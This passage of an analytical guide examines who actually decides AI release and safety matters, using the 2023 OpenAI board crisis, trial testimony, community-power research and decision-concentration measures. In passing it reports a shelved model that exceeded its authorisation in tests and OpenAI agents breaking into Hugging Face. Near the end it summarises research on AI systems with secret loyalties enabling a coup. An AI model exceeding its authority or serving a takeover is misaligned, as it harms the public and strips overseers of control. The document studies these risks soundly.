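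The staff and Microsoft explanations support each other, so their probabilities should not add up to 100%. It seems about 90% likely that the board would not have rehired Altman that week without the staff's threat. It is much less certain, perhaps 60% likely, that the threat would have failed without Microsoft. These figures are rough judgments, and someone who thinks the employees would have followed Altman anywhere would lower the second one.

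The directors still had some bargaining power. Fortune reported that Altman returned without a board seat and with a review to come, although D'Angelo was the only one of the four directors who had removed him to stay on the board. That week, the staff and Microsoft had real authority over who ran the company. That doesn't mean either had authority over OpenAI's ordinary safety decisions, since few employees would threaten to resign over those.

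### What the Musk trial added

Much of this evidence became public because Musk sued OpenAI in 2024. He alleged that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had broken promises to keep it a charity. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury of nine unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The judge accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*.

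Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explained that the jurors never weighed the merits, and the allegations about Altman's conduct remained largely unresolved. The verdict is therefore no evidence about whether he misled the directors. Musk announced an appeal, according to Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*.

The testimony is more useful than the verdict because witnesses gave it under oath and opposing lawyers could challenge it. But it came out of a contest over credibility, and both sides chose their exhibits with that in mind. Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reported that Musk's lawyer told jurors the defendants could not win if they did not believe Altman, while OpenAI's lawyer argued that documents and witnesses corroborated Altman and not Musk.

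Murati and Sutskever, both witnesses, now run their own AI companies, so they might benefit from damage to OpenAI. But Sutskever testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion. That gives him a strong reason to protect the company's reputation, which makes his criticism of its chief executive somewhat more credible.

Press reports of a trial are a further step away from the evidence. Khaleej Times reported that Murati accused Altman of "creating chaos". Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* attributes the same phrase to her but says she was accusing Musk. The Khaleej Times version fits the rest of her reported testimony better, but an investigator should check the recording before relying on the phrase.

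### The disputed safety reviews

In 2022 and 2023, OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models before release. Three claims about the board are relevant to who actually decided whether a model was ready.

According to Keach Hagey's March 2025 report in the Wall Street Journal, Altman told directors in the winter of 2022 that the joint board had approved three contested additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one. The joint board's minutes would be the best test of this claim, because they presumably predate the dispute.

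Murati's claim concerns a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared the model to skip the joint board's review. Asked whether he was telling the truth, she answered "no", according to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026). If she is right, Altman could exempt a model from review without overruling anybody, by reporting legal advice that the lawyers hadn't given.

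Sutskever's memo contained the same allegation, but it adds almost nothing to Murati's account. He testified that he got the allegation from her, never spoke to Jason Kwon, the lawyer in question, and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge". The screenshots that Murati supplied could add a great deal to her account if they include Kwon's own words.

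The remaining claim concerns Microsoft. Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI policy researcher, testified that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the joint board had evaluated it. According to CryptoRank, she said the model posed no major risk but the precedent mattered. In 2024 Microsoft first denied to the New York Times that its Indian tests had used GPT-4, and later acknowledged that some had used an early version without prior review. This claim is now the best supported of the three, but it is mainly evidence that Microsoft could bypass the review. To connect it to Altman, an investigator would need to establish when he learned of the release and what he told the directors.

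Altman rejected the general charge of dishonesty, testifying that he was an "honest and trustworthy" businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, he spoke of "misunderstandings" and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." He may have misunderstood what a lawyer told him, or confused a planned approval with a completed one. The lawyers' written advice could show whether his statement to Murati was false, but it probably wouldn't show whether he knew it was false.

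### A thin case: GPT-6.1 Astra

Outsiders know much less about why OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was shelving the model's public release, planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. In its headline, Reuters attributed the decision to "OpenAI" without saying who inside the company made it.

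OpenAI's published rules give roles to its leadership, the Safety Advisory Group and the nonprofit's safety committee. That suggests several explanations, each of which should have left different records:

| Explanation | Record one would expect |
|---|---|
| Leadership followed the advisory group | A recommendation against release, dated before the decision |
| Leadership decided without the group | A message from leadership, with no earlier recommendation |
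| The safety committee stopped the release | A committee minute or a written instruction to the company |
| The government asked for a delay, as it had for GPT-5.6 | Correspondence with a federal agency |
| The product team withdrew its own proposal | A cancelled launch plan, perhaps with no formal decision at all |

The public evidence supports the claim that OpenAI dropped its October plan and that worrying test results were the reported reason. The rules make it likely that Altman or his designee had the final say, but this is inferred from the chart, not from evidence about this decision. The case does not yet prove that OpenAI's safety staff have a veto or that Altman personally chose caution over revenue, though either could be true.

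### Common errors

The most obvious error is to assume that whoever signed a decision made it, but an investigator who has learned to distrust signatures can just as easily err by looking for a hidden decider in every case. OpenAI's board signed the decisions to remove Altman on 17 November 2023 and to rehire him four days later. It appears to have made the first freely and the second under heavy pressure. It helps to ask what would have happened if the signatory had refused. Without the directors' votes on 17 November, Altman would have stayed. If they had refused to rehire him, little of the company might have remained.

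Hindsight makes an outcome look more predictable than it was. In an experiment published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a 19th-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. People who knew the result gave it a higher probability than those who didn't, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know.

Hindsight makes the staff revolt at OpenAI look inevitable, which can make an investigator too quick to conclude that the directors never had real power or that they acted recklessly. WilmerHale found that they did not expect to destabilise the company. To judge what they could have known, the investigator should ignore everything dated after 17 November and ask how likely a revolt looked on the remaining evidence. Microsoft's support for Murati that day suggests that it also misjudged the likelihood of a revolt.

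**Believing whoever spoke most** is harder to notice because a story seems better supported each time someone repeats it. Toner has described the removal in a podcast and in testimony, and many articles repeat her version. D'Angelo has said much less in public, although he voted in both decisions, probably asked for Sutskever's memo and is the only one of the four who stayed on the board. His recollection could change the reconstruction more than another interview with Toner. One precaution is to list everyone who was present and mark those who have never given an account.

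## Measuring concentration across many decisions

One decision can be an exception, so showing that an office controls a whole class of decisions requires counting many of them. For much of the 1950s and 1960s, political scientists and sociologists studying who ran American cities argued about what to count. Their methods also work for AI companies and government agencies, and fail in much the same ways.

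### Posts, reputations and decisions

In *The Power Elite* (1956), the sociologist C. Wright Mills identified the powerful by the posts they held. He argued that the people at the top of the largest corporations, the military and the federal executive made the major decisions in the United States. This method requires little more than an organisation chart, but a post gives its holder only the opportunity to decide. In *Democracy's Power Structure* (1962), a review of a book about power in one American city, Dennis Wrong called treating potential power as actual power perhaps the most common basic error in the field.

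Floyd Hunter used reputation to measure influence in *Community Power Structure* (1953). He collected the names of prominent people in Atlanta and asked 14 judges to pick the most influential, which gave him a list of 40. He concluded that a small group of business leaders dominated the city. This method can find influential people whom an organization chart would miss, such as a chief of staff. But Dennis Wrong considered it little more than a refined way of asking who the "big shots" were. If ten employees of an AI company all name the chief of staff as the person who decides on releases, they may all have heard it from the same colleague.

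In *Who Governs?* (1961), the book that Wrong was reviewing, the Yale political scientist Robert Dahl counted decisions in New Haven, Connecticut, in three "issue-areas": party nominations, urban redevelopment and public schools. Dahl and his assistants used interviews and public records to identify who took part, and interviewed fifty prominent citizens. The part on schools covered eight decisions between 1953 and 1959, including an eye-testing programme and new procedures for promoting teachers.

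For each decision, Dahl recorded who had made a successful proposal, who had vetoed someone else's, and whose proposals had failed. He then ranked people by their share of all the successes, according to a passage quoted in Lukes's *Power* (2021). This ranking favours people who make many proposals. If a chief executive makes 20 proposals and wins 10, while the head of testing makes five and wins them all, the chief executive has two-thirds of the successes but only half the head of testing's success rate.

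Success rates have a different weakness, which is that they don't show whether a leader dominates a council or avoids introducing anything likely to fail. The University of Illinois Chicago (2021) compared two Chicago mayors and found that neither had lost a council vote on an issue they introduced or championed. Either explanation could account for their records.

Dahl found that only a few people had much direct influence in New Haven, and that they were mostly different people in each issue-area. The mayor, Richard Lee, linked the issue-areas as head of a coalition that also limited what he could do. Dahl also compared the city's 231 "social notables", families who had attended an exclusive ball, with its 238 "economic notables", such as bank directors and owners of large properties. Only 24 people were in both groups, and he concluded that most of the city's leading businesspeople were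 not part of its social elite. He rejected the idea of a ruling elite mainly because neither group played much part in the decisions he studied.

In *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff repeated the comparison but defined the social elite by membership of three clubs. He found that 43% of Dahl's own economic notables belonged to at least one of them, whereas Dahl had found an overlap of about 10%. Domhoff's social elite was also much bigger, at roughly 1,350 families, and a bigger group will usually overlap more with any other. Neither figure is simply right. Similarly, a chief executive's share of a company's decisions may depend on whether the investigator counts the chief of staff as part of her office. It is best to settle such questions before counting.

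A more damaging criticism comes from Domhoff, who argues that Dahl had no access to important written records and accepted what the mayor and his aides told him about their own role in redevelopment. If so, when Dahl counted decisions, he credited the mayor with work that business leaders and Yale had started earlier. A table of decisions can look objective even when most of its entries come from one side's account.

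### Issues that never come to a decision

In "Two Faces of Power" (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's method ignored the power to keep an issue from coming up. They later called a use of this power a "nondecision", defined as a decision that suppresses or thwarts a challenge to the decision-maker's values or interests. Suppose a head of product persuades the chief of staff to remove a proposal for longer testing from every monthly agenda. She gets her way each month, but a tally of decisions records neither her successes nor the testers' defeats.

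Dahl's defenders, including his former student Nelson Polsby, objected to the idea of nondecisions. Lukes recounts the critics' argument that when people fail to act because they expect a refusal, nothing has happened that anyone could verify. Bachrach and Baratz answered that nondecisions are themselves observable decisions, although people may not make them openly or even consciously.

Baldwin defends Dahl differently in *The Faces of Power Revisited*, pointing out that Bachrach and Baratz attacked only one of the six measures of influence in *Who Governs?* and that Dahl's book discusses how issues stay off the agenda. This shows that Dahl didn't overlook the problem, but his count of successful proposals and vetoes still omits issues that were kept off the agenda. That count is the measure an investigator of AI decisions would most naturally copy.

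The disagreement is smaller in practice than in theory. An investigator can give an email that removes an item from an agenda its own row in the table, like any other decision. The table can also include draft agendas, withdrawn proposals and items that a committee keeps postponing. But an idea that nobody dared to mention leaves no record, so the critics of nondecisions have a point about those cases.

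In *Aseptic Neutrality*, Petras (1970) made the related criticism that Dahl had examined only issues that government officials decide, and had left out corporate decisions about jobs and investment. The paper is polemical, but its point also applies to AI safety. A study of release decisions alone would miss whoever decides how many people and computers the testing team gets.

Unclear definitions can also cause problems. According to *Power in New Haven* (1972), Dahl's *Who Governs?* never explains what counts as a "veto" and gives different totals for the same thing on two pages.

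### A coding sheet for twelve decisions

A coding sheet has one row for each decision and a fixed set of questions to answer about it. The table below is a shortened sheet for one year at the invented company, whose safety committee advises the chief executive and decides a few matters itself. An office had the "last word" if its choice took effect and it could have chosen otherwise. Engineers carried out all twelve decisions.

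| Decision | Proposed by | Committee's advice | Last word | Result | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Release model A | Product | Go ahead | Chief executive | Released | Board |
| 2. Release model B | Chief executive | Delay | Chief executive | Released | Chief executive |
| 3. Release model C | Chief executive | Go ahead | Chief executive | Released | Chief executive |
| 4. Release model D | Chief executive | Delay | Chief executive | Delayed | Chief executive |
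| 5. Use model C internally | Product | Go ahead | Chief executive | Allowed | Board |
| 6. Train a larger model | Chief executive | Go ahead | Chief executive | Started | Chief executive |
| 7. Shorten the tests | Product | Refuse | Chief executive | Shortened | Chief executive |
| 8. Drop one test | Product | Refuse | Chief executive | Dropped | Board |
| 9. Admit more customers | Chief executive | Go ahead | Chief executive | Admitted | Board |
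| 10. Add a test | Testing | None | Safety committee | Added | Board |
| 11. Apply the safety framework to a doubtful case | Testing | None | Safety committee | Applied | Board |
| 12. Change the safety framework | Chief executive | None | Board | Changed | Board |

A full sheet would also have columns for the evidence behind each entry, the coder's confidence in it, and what each participant wanted before the discussion began. The last column helps the coder account for people who stay quiet because they expect to lose. Baldwin reports that Dahl revised his definition of influence in 1976 to focus on preferences, partly because this made it easier to take account of anticipated reactions.

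#### How many deciders?

The chief executive had the last word in nine decisions, the safety committee in two and the board in one. Economists measure how concentrated a market is by squaring each firm's share and adding up the results, and the same sum works for decisions:

(9/12)² + (2/12)² + (1/12)² = 86/144 ≈ 0.597

The sum is 1 if one office decides everything, and 1/*n* if *n* offices decide equally often. Dividing 1 by the sum therefore gives the number of equally powerful offices that would produce the same concentration. Here that number is 1/0.597, or about 1.7.

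This figure can make control look shared when it mixes different kinds of decision. Suppose that in another company the product team decides four releases, the testing team four questions about tests, and the security team four questions about security. The sum is 0.333, the same as for three deciders with equal shares, although each team alone has the last word in its own field. Dahl called a similar pattern in city politics "independent sovereignties" and distinguished it from a coalition whose leaders bargain over everything. An investigator should calculate the sum separately for each class of decision. In the table, it is 1 for the four releases, because the chief executive had the last word on all of them.

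The last word is also only one of the four rights in the definition of concentration. The chief executive proposed, approved and checked three of the four releases and the decision to train a larger model. Control over releases therefore looks close to concentrated, but control over the other eight decisions doesn't, although she had the last word in five of them.

#### Advice and overrides

The committee advised the chief executive on all nine of her decisions, and she followed its advice in six, or 67%. In five of those six, the committee had told her to go ahead with something she presumably wanted to do anyway, so the 67% is weak evidence that she respects its advice.

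The four cases in which the committee advised her to delay or refuse are more revealing. She overrode the committee in three of them, or 75%. Both percentages are correct, but a company that wanted to look good would publish the first. The committee seems to have changed only one decision, the delay of model D, and even there she may have had her own reasons.

#### Do two coders agree?

Deciding who had the last word takes judgment, so two people should fill in the sheet separately. Suppose the second coder thinks the committee settled decisions 4 and 5, because the chief executive signed its paper each time without changing it. The two coders then agree on ten of the twelve decisions, or 83%.

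Some of that agreement would occur by chance, since both coders chose the chief executive most of the time. Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement, corrects for this. The first coder's totals are 9, 2 and 1, and the second coder's are 7, 4 and 1. If both had assigned these totals at random, they would have agreed on (9 × 7 + 2 × 4 + 1 × 1)/144 of the decisions, which is exactly half. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most there could have been:

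(0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) ≈ 0.67

A kappa of 0.67 is probably good enough for a tentative conclusion but not for a firm one. The disagreement matters because the second coder's totals give a sum of 0.458, or about 2.2 deciders instead of 1.7. The coders should discuss the two rows and look for more evidence. If they still disagree, publishing both figures is more honest than averaging them.

### Scoring the written rules

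Some measures can be calculated from the decision-making rules alone, without data on actual decisions. Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published the best known of these in 1954. If the people or bodies with a say in a decision join its supporters one at a time, the one that adds the last bit of support the rules require is "pivotal". The Shapley–Shubik index of a person or body is the share of all possible orders of joining in which it is pivotal.

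Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together make the final decision on ordinary releases. If both must agree, whoever joins second is pivotal. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each scores 1/2. When a decision depends heavily on marginal risk, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. The four parties can join in 24 orders, and each comes last in six, so each scores 1/4.

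At OpenAI, the chief executive or a designee decides, the board may reverse the decision, and the Safety Advisory Group only recommends. A release needs the leader's approval and the board's willingness to let it stand. The three can join in six orders:

| Order of joining | Pivotal |
|---|---|
| Leader, board, advisory group | Board |
| Leader, advisory group, board | Board |
| Advisory group, leader, board | Board |
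| Board, leader, advisory group | Leader |
| Board, advisory group, leader | Leader |
| Advisory group, board, leader | Leader |

The leader and the board each score 1/2, and the advisory group scores 0. Since October 2025, the nonprofit's safety committee has also been able to halt a release. If we count the committee as a separate veto holder, the leader, the board and the committee each score 1/3.

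These scores depend on how one reads the rules. OpenAI's framework lets the board reverse a decision or order a different course. If that includes ordering a release that the leader has refused, the board can get its way without the leader's agreement. Leaving the nonprofit's committee aside, the board then scores 1 and the leader 0. This reading of the formal rights is defensible, but the scores would be a very strange description of a company whose chief executive decides on every release.

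The index is more useful for shareholdings, where intuition is often wrong. If three shareholders have 49%, 49% and 2% of the votes and a majority decides, any two can win together, so each scores 1/3. A shareholder with three-fifths of the votes, like Mark Zuckerberg at Meta, scores 1, and everyone else scores 0.

#### When the index misleads

The index assumes that each member decides independently and that every order of joining is equally likely. Anthropic's policy leaves open whether the chief executive can replace the Responsible Scaling Officer at will. If so, the chief executive's agreement would be enough, and the realistic scores would be 1 for the chief executive and 0 for the officer, although the written rule would still give each 1/2.

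Most cases are less extreme. If an investigator thinks there is an 80% chance that the officer would give way under pressure, the chief executive's score is roughly 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9. The 80% is the investigator's judgment of the officer's independence, and all the important evidence goes into that judgment rather than the index.

A board that never acts creates the same problem. If OpenAI's directors always let the leader's decisions stand because they hear of them too late, the leader has all the real authority. But as with any unused override, the leader may instead be avoiding proposals that the directors would reverse, in which case the scores of 1/2 each might be about right. The index gives the same scores in both cases, so it is mainly useful for comparing sets of written rules.

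### Measures from company and network research

In 1992 Sydney Finkelstein proposed a way to measure the power of individual executives, which improves on Mills's method by looking at more than posts. He distinguished four dimensions:

- **Structural power** comes from rank, and shows in titles and relative pay.
- **Ownership power** comes from shares, or from being a founder or a founder's relative.
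- **Expert power** comes from experience in the areas that matter most to the company.
- **Prestige power** comes from outside standing, such as seats on other boards and an elite education.

Finkelstein found that executives' backgrounds predicted a company's strategy better when he gave more weight to the more powerful executives. The method is attractive for AI companies with public securities filings, because outsiders can find much of the information in those filings and in biographies. At Meta, Zuckerberg would score very highly on structural and ownership power. But the power scores apply to a person across everything the company does, so they can't show whether an executive who could control the safety tests takes any interest in them.

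The Aston scale measures how centralised an organisation's decisions are. Derek Pugh, David Hickson and their colleagues developed it in the 1960s at the English university it is named after. Researchers take a standard list of 37 decisions, such as appointing a supervisor or setting a price. For each one, they ask whose agreement people need before they can act. Each decision's score rises with that person's level, from 0 for an ordinary worker to 5 for someone above the chief executive. In a study of 52 organisations around Birmingham, the researchers found that decisions were more centralised in those that depended heavily on a parent company or other outside body.

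Asking whose agreement people need before acting works well in interviews because it separates the approval that allows them to act from later signatures. An investigator could replace the 37 decisions with a list of decisions about AI models. But like any measure of centralisation, the scale can't show whether one office decides alone.

Network researchers use messages instead. They draw a link between two people who exchange emails or pass papers to each other, then calculate how central each person is. One measure, "betweenness", is the share of the shortest routes between other people that pass through a given person, so it is a natural way to look for gatekeepers. In a 1984 study of 140 non-supervisory employees at a newspaper publisher, Daniel Brass found that colleagues and supervisors tended to rate those in more central positions as more influential.

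Suppose three teams and the chief executive of the invented company communicate only through the chief of staff. These four form six pairs, and every route between them passes through the chief of staff, whose betweenness is therefore 6/6, or 1. If the testing team then gets a direct line to the chief executive, only one of the six routes changes. The score falls only to 5/6, or 0.83, even though the chief of staff can no longer keep a test report from the chief executive. A better measure would count only the routes that test reports take.

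Email also gives a distorted picture of influence. An assistant who forwards every message can be very central in the email network without deciding anything, while a powerful executive who prefers the telephone may look peripheral. Outsiders rarely have access to a company's email, though a court or a legislative inquiry might obtain enough of it for this kind of analysis.

### What spoils the numbers

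#### Contested decisions are easier to see

Suppose a company makes 100 decisions on releases and updates in a year. The chief executive makes the ten difficult ones, and a release manager makes the 90 routine ones. Newspapers report all ten difficult decisions and two routine ones. An investigator who relies on those reports would calculate that the chief executive made 83% of the decisions (ten of twelve), when the true share is 10%.

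The remedy is to take the decisions from a list that somebody made for another purpose, such as every model release for which the company published test results over two years. The investigator then looks for evidence on each decision, including the routine ones. This still leaves out models the company abandoned before release, so it helps to add any that appear in incident reports or court exhibits.

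An outsider will have to leave many rows blank. Suppose she can identify who had the last word on only seven of twelve decisions, and it was the chief executive on six and the committee on one. The chief executive's share is then somewhere between 6/12 and 11/12. If the chief executive made all five unknown decisions, the sum of squares is 0.85, or about 1.2 deciders. If five other offices made one each, it is 0.29, or about 3.4 deciders. Publishing this range is much better than dropping the blank rows, which would treat the decisions with public evidence as typical of the others.

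Ratings of written policies, such as SaferAI's, can't fill in the blanks.

#### Some decisions matter more than others

The twelve decisions in the coding sheet count equally, though changing the safety framework could affect every later release. If that change counts as five decisions, the chief executive has 9 of the 16 points, the committee 2 and the board 5. The sum falls from 0.597 to 0.43, or about 2.3 deciders. If the investigator instead thinks training a larger model was the important decision and counts it as five, the chief executive has 13 of the 16 points. The sum then rises from 0.597 to 0.68, or about 1.5 deciders.

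No choice of weights is neutral, but an investigator can at least choose them before finding out who decided what, and publish the unweighted result as well. Domhoff's criticism of the New Haven study was partly about weight. He dismissed the eight school decisions as minor and argued that business leaders controlled what mattered to them, the schools' spending, through a separate finance board.

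#### People avoid proposals that will fail

An override rate can fall because a committee has gained influence or because it has given up objecting. Suppose the committee objects to eight releases in one year and the chief executive overrides six of its objections, a rate of 75%. The next year it objects to only two releases, both so dangerous that she agrees at once. The override rate drops to zero, but the committee may now be letting through releases that it would have opposed a year earlier. Reports should therefore give the number of objections alongside the rate, as well as some measure of how many releases warranted an objection, such as the number with worrying test results.

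The evidence from New Haven is ambiguous in the same way. According to Ricottone's notes on Dahl's *Who Governs?*, a citizens' commission on redevelopment, with over 400 members on its committees, rarely opposed the mayor. The commission may simply have approved whatever he proposed. But Dahl also thought that the mayor's side used it to find out what prominent citizens would accept. If the mayor dropped plans because he expected the commission to reject them, it had power over him even though it rarely opposed him.

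Lukes (2012) raises the harder problem of telling whether people who show no visible conflict agree freely or because somebody has shaped their beliefs. A safety team that hears every week that rivals are about to release something worse may sincerely come to support shorter tests. Asking its members what they wanted before each decision won't show why they agree, because their answers will match the outcome. An investigator could compare their views with those of similar staff elsewhere, or with what they wrote when they joined, though people also change their minds for good reasons.

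## Judging whether a single decider makes AI decisions safer or worse

Counting who makes each release decision can show that one chief executive settles nearly all of them, but not that anyone is worse off as a result. She might stop a dangerous model that a committee would have argued about for a week, or release one that any colleague with a veto would have stopped.

### Speed, responsibility and the power to stop

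In *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that the United States should have a single president instead of two equals or a president bound by a council. He thought one person would act with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch" than any group, and that rivals sharing the office could paralyse the government in an emergency. AI companies can face such emergencies too. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face over about three days in July 2026, so a board that needed a week to meet would have been too late to stop them.

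Hamilton did not favor speed in legislatures, where he wrote that haste does more harm than good and disagreement encourages deliberation. Releasing a model seems closer to passing a law than to fighting a war, because the company normally has weeks to decide and sets its own deadline. His argument is therefore a much stronger case for letting one person stop a model than for letting one person release one. Even stopping a model would probably be faster if any of three people could switch it off, since a sole decider might be asleep.

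Hamilton's other argument was that sharing an office "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". In 1980, the political scientist Dennis Thompson described a similar difficulty, "the problem of many hands": when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say who is morally responsible for it. After a disastrous release, the testers could blame the advisory group, the group could blame the chief executive, and the chief executive could blame the group's advice. If one person had made the decision, the public would at least know who was responsible.

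Thompson, however, wanted to judge each official by what they had contributed and known, rather than automatically blame whoever was at the top. He did not conclude that one official should decide. A good record of who proposed, advised on and approved a decision would make it possible to judge officials this way without a sole decider. Knowing who decided is also of limited use if nobody can hold that person to account, as with a chief executive who controls most of the shareholders' votes.

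A single decider can also end a project that the people working on it want to continue. In 1969 Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ended the American programme to develop them, despite resistance from the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The programme might have survived if each part of the government could have vetoed ending it. This seems a better argument for concentration than the one about speed, because a large AI project also has staff, investors and suppliers who would lose out if it were cancelled. However, Nixon had information from several agencies, which reviewed the programme before he decided. The same authority would have let him continue the programme even if all of them had advised him to end it.

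### Error, conflicts of interest and capture

When one person decides, her mistake takes effect unless somebody changes her mind. She may also have a reason not to listen, such as a bonus that depends on the launch date.

When one office decides, outsiders who want a favourable decision need to persuade only that office. Suppose a lobbyist has a 30% chance of persuading any given official, independently of the others. The lobbyist succeeds 30% of the time if one official decides, but only 9% of the time if two must agree. Requiring both to agree also makes obstruction easier, because a company that wants to keep a rival's model off the market needs to persuade only one of the two, and its chance of doing so is 1 − 0.7², or 51%. A finding by Amazon prompted the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic in June 2026, which suggests how quickly an outsider can get results when one office can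 act alone, though it isn't evidence that Amazon had captured the department.

Concentrated decision rights also pass to the next person in the post. *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) finds, in a model, that the quality of managers varies more over time when the power to appoint them is centralised, because one leader's good or bad judgment affects many appointments. Employees who trust the current chief executive therefore still have reason to ask what a worse successor could do with the same powers.

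### What a second reviewer adds

*The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) compares ways of arranging people who all make errors of judgment. The paper is about economic projects, but its calculation also works for AI systems. Suppose a reviewer passes a safe system with probability 0.9 and an unsafe one with probability 0.2. In what Sah and Stiglitz call a hierarchy, a second reviewer examines whatever the first one passes, and both must approve. In a "polyarchy", a system that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, and either can approve it.

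If two independent reviewers each approve a system with probability *p*, and both must approve it, the system passes with probability *p*². If one approval is enough, it passes with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)².

| Arrangement | Safe systems passed | Unsafe systems passed |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 90% | 20% |
| Two, and both must agree | 81% | 4% |
| Two, and either suffices | 99% | 36% |
| Both must agree, but the second always copies the first | 90% | 20% |
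| Both must agree, but the second copies the first half the time | 85.5% | 12% |
| Three, and any two must agree | 97.2% | 10.4% |

Out of 100 systems, 90 of them safe, requiring a second approval blocks about 8.1 more safe systems and 1.6 more unsafe ones. The second approval is worth requiring if an unsafe release does more than about five times as much harm as a safe release does good. That may not be true of a minor chatbot update, but it would easily be true of a model that could help someone build a weapon.

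Letting either reviewer approve has exactly the opposite effect, adding 8.1 safe systems and 1.6 unsafe ones. So if unsafe releases are bad enough, requiring both to agree beats a lone reviewer, and if they aren't, letting either approve does. A lone reviewer never makes the best decisions in this example. **The case for her has to rest on cost, speed or responsibility.**

*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985), also by Sah and Stiglitz, explains that enough deciders in the right arrangement could choose perfectly, provided each does better than chance. The expense of so many reviews prevents this. If both members of a committee examine all 100 systems, they do 200 reviews. In a hierarchy, the second reviewer examines only the 83 systems that the first passes, so the total is 183. Their *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (1988) analyses this trade-off between accuracy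 and expense, and finds that more scrutiny is worthwhile when the proposals are worse.

#### When the second signature is worth less

In practice, reviewers are rarely independent. If the chief executive and the head of testing read the same report, and the testers missed a dangerous capability, both will probably approve the model. Requiring ten more people to approve it based on that report would add very little protection.

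Reviewers also change their behaviour when they know somebody else will check. In Sah and Stiglitz's 1985 model, each reviewer in a hierarchy sensibly sets a lower bar than a firm in a polyarchy would. In practice, reviewers can lower the bar too far. If two reviewers each pass 95% of safe systems and 50% of unsafe ones, together they pass about 90% of safe systems and 25% of unsafe ones, which is worse than one careful reviewer would do.

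A second reviewer is more valuable when the first has a conflict of interest. The model assumes that all reviewers want the same thing, but suppose a bonus leads the chief executive to pass 80% of unsafe systems. If an independent head of testing has a veto and the original error rate of 20%, only 0.8 × 0.2, or 16%, of unsafe systems would be approved. That share could return to 80% if the chief executive can dismiss the head of testing for using the veto.

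### Powerful chief executives and variable results

Some evidence about single deciders comes from ordinary companies. In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Almeida and Ferreira studied 336 large American firms from 1992 to 1999, excluding financial firms and utilities. They expected companies with powerful chief executives to have more extreme results, both good and bad, because those executives don't have to compromise.

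They used three signs of power: whether the chief executive had founded the company, was the only executive on the board, and also held the other top titles. They measured how much each company's monthly stock returns differed from the returns predicted from the overall market.

| Sign of power | Share of yearly observations | Effect on how far returns strayed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive is a founder | 9% | About 18.5% further |
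| No other executive on the board | 29% | About 4.6% further |
| Chief executive holds the other top titles | 41% | No clear effect |

These figures are adjusted for company size, age, industry, debt and several other factors. When Adams and colleagues instead measured how much each company's own returns varied over the eight years, the founder effect was about 22% and the other two effects were not statistically clear.

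The research found no evidence that companies with powerful chief executives did worse on average. These companies were among both the best and the worst performers. This effect was close to zero except in industries where managers have a lot of freedom.

Volatile companies might give their chief executives more power, rather than powerful chief executives making companies more volatile. To test this, Adams and colleagues used whether a company's founder had died, because a dead founder can't be chief executive and the company's recent results are unlikely to have caused the death. The founder effect became larger. This makes a causal effect more plausible, though companies with dead founders may differ from the others in ways the controls didn't account for.

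Surprisingly, they found that companies whose chief executive helped choose directors had no more variable results than companies whose chief executive didn't. This fits the view that the power to appoint a safety committee is weak evidence of control over its decisions. But outside directors may have had little influence on their companies' decisions, whoever chose the directors.

#### Limits of the comparison with AI

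AI companies probably resemble the industries where managers have a lot of freedom, because their products are new and regulation is light. If so, a powerful chief executive could have a larger effect than average. But stock returns measure what shareholders gain and lose, so a release could raise the share price while harming people who own no shares.

Adams and colleagues also chose companies that were among the 500 largest in 1998. Their sample leaves out firms that collapsed earlier, and such disasters are the cases that matter most for safety. As a result, powerful chief executives may look better on average than they were.

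Variability is worse for safety than for investment. Suppose a cautious company produces a benefit of 2 every year, while a bold one alternates between a benefit of 10 and a loss of 6. Both average 2, so an investor with shares in many companies may not prefer either. But if a loss of 6 means a catastrophe from which nobody recovers, there will be no later gains to offset it.

The Irish Times' *Beware of powerful CEOs* describes a paper in the *Journal of Corporate Finance* that linked powerful chief executives to a higher risk of sudden share price falls and a greater tendency to withhold bad news. In an AI company, that news could include safety incidents.

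However, psychologists have found that discussion can push a group towards riskier choices instead of moderating its members, as Adams and colleagues acknowledge. A safety committee might therefore approve a model that one sceptical executive would have refused.

### When staff can no longer refuse

Today even a very powerful leader needs other people to carry out orders. In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that advanced AI could remove this need, letting one person or a small group seize control of a country. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader. The head of an AI project could also build systems with secret loyalties, or keep the most capable ones for private use.

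**The need for other people's cooperation is an important check on a decider now.** The 2023 staff revolt at OpenAI is an example. But people usually obey, and most coups have needed the support of only part of an army. If this check is already weak, losing it matters less.

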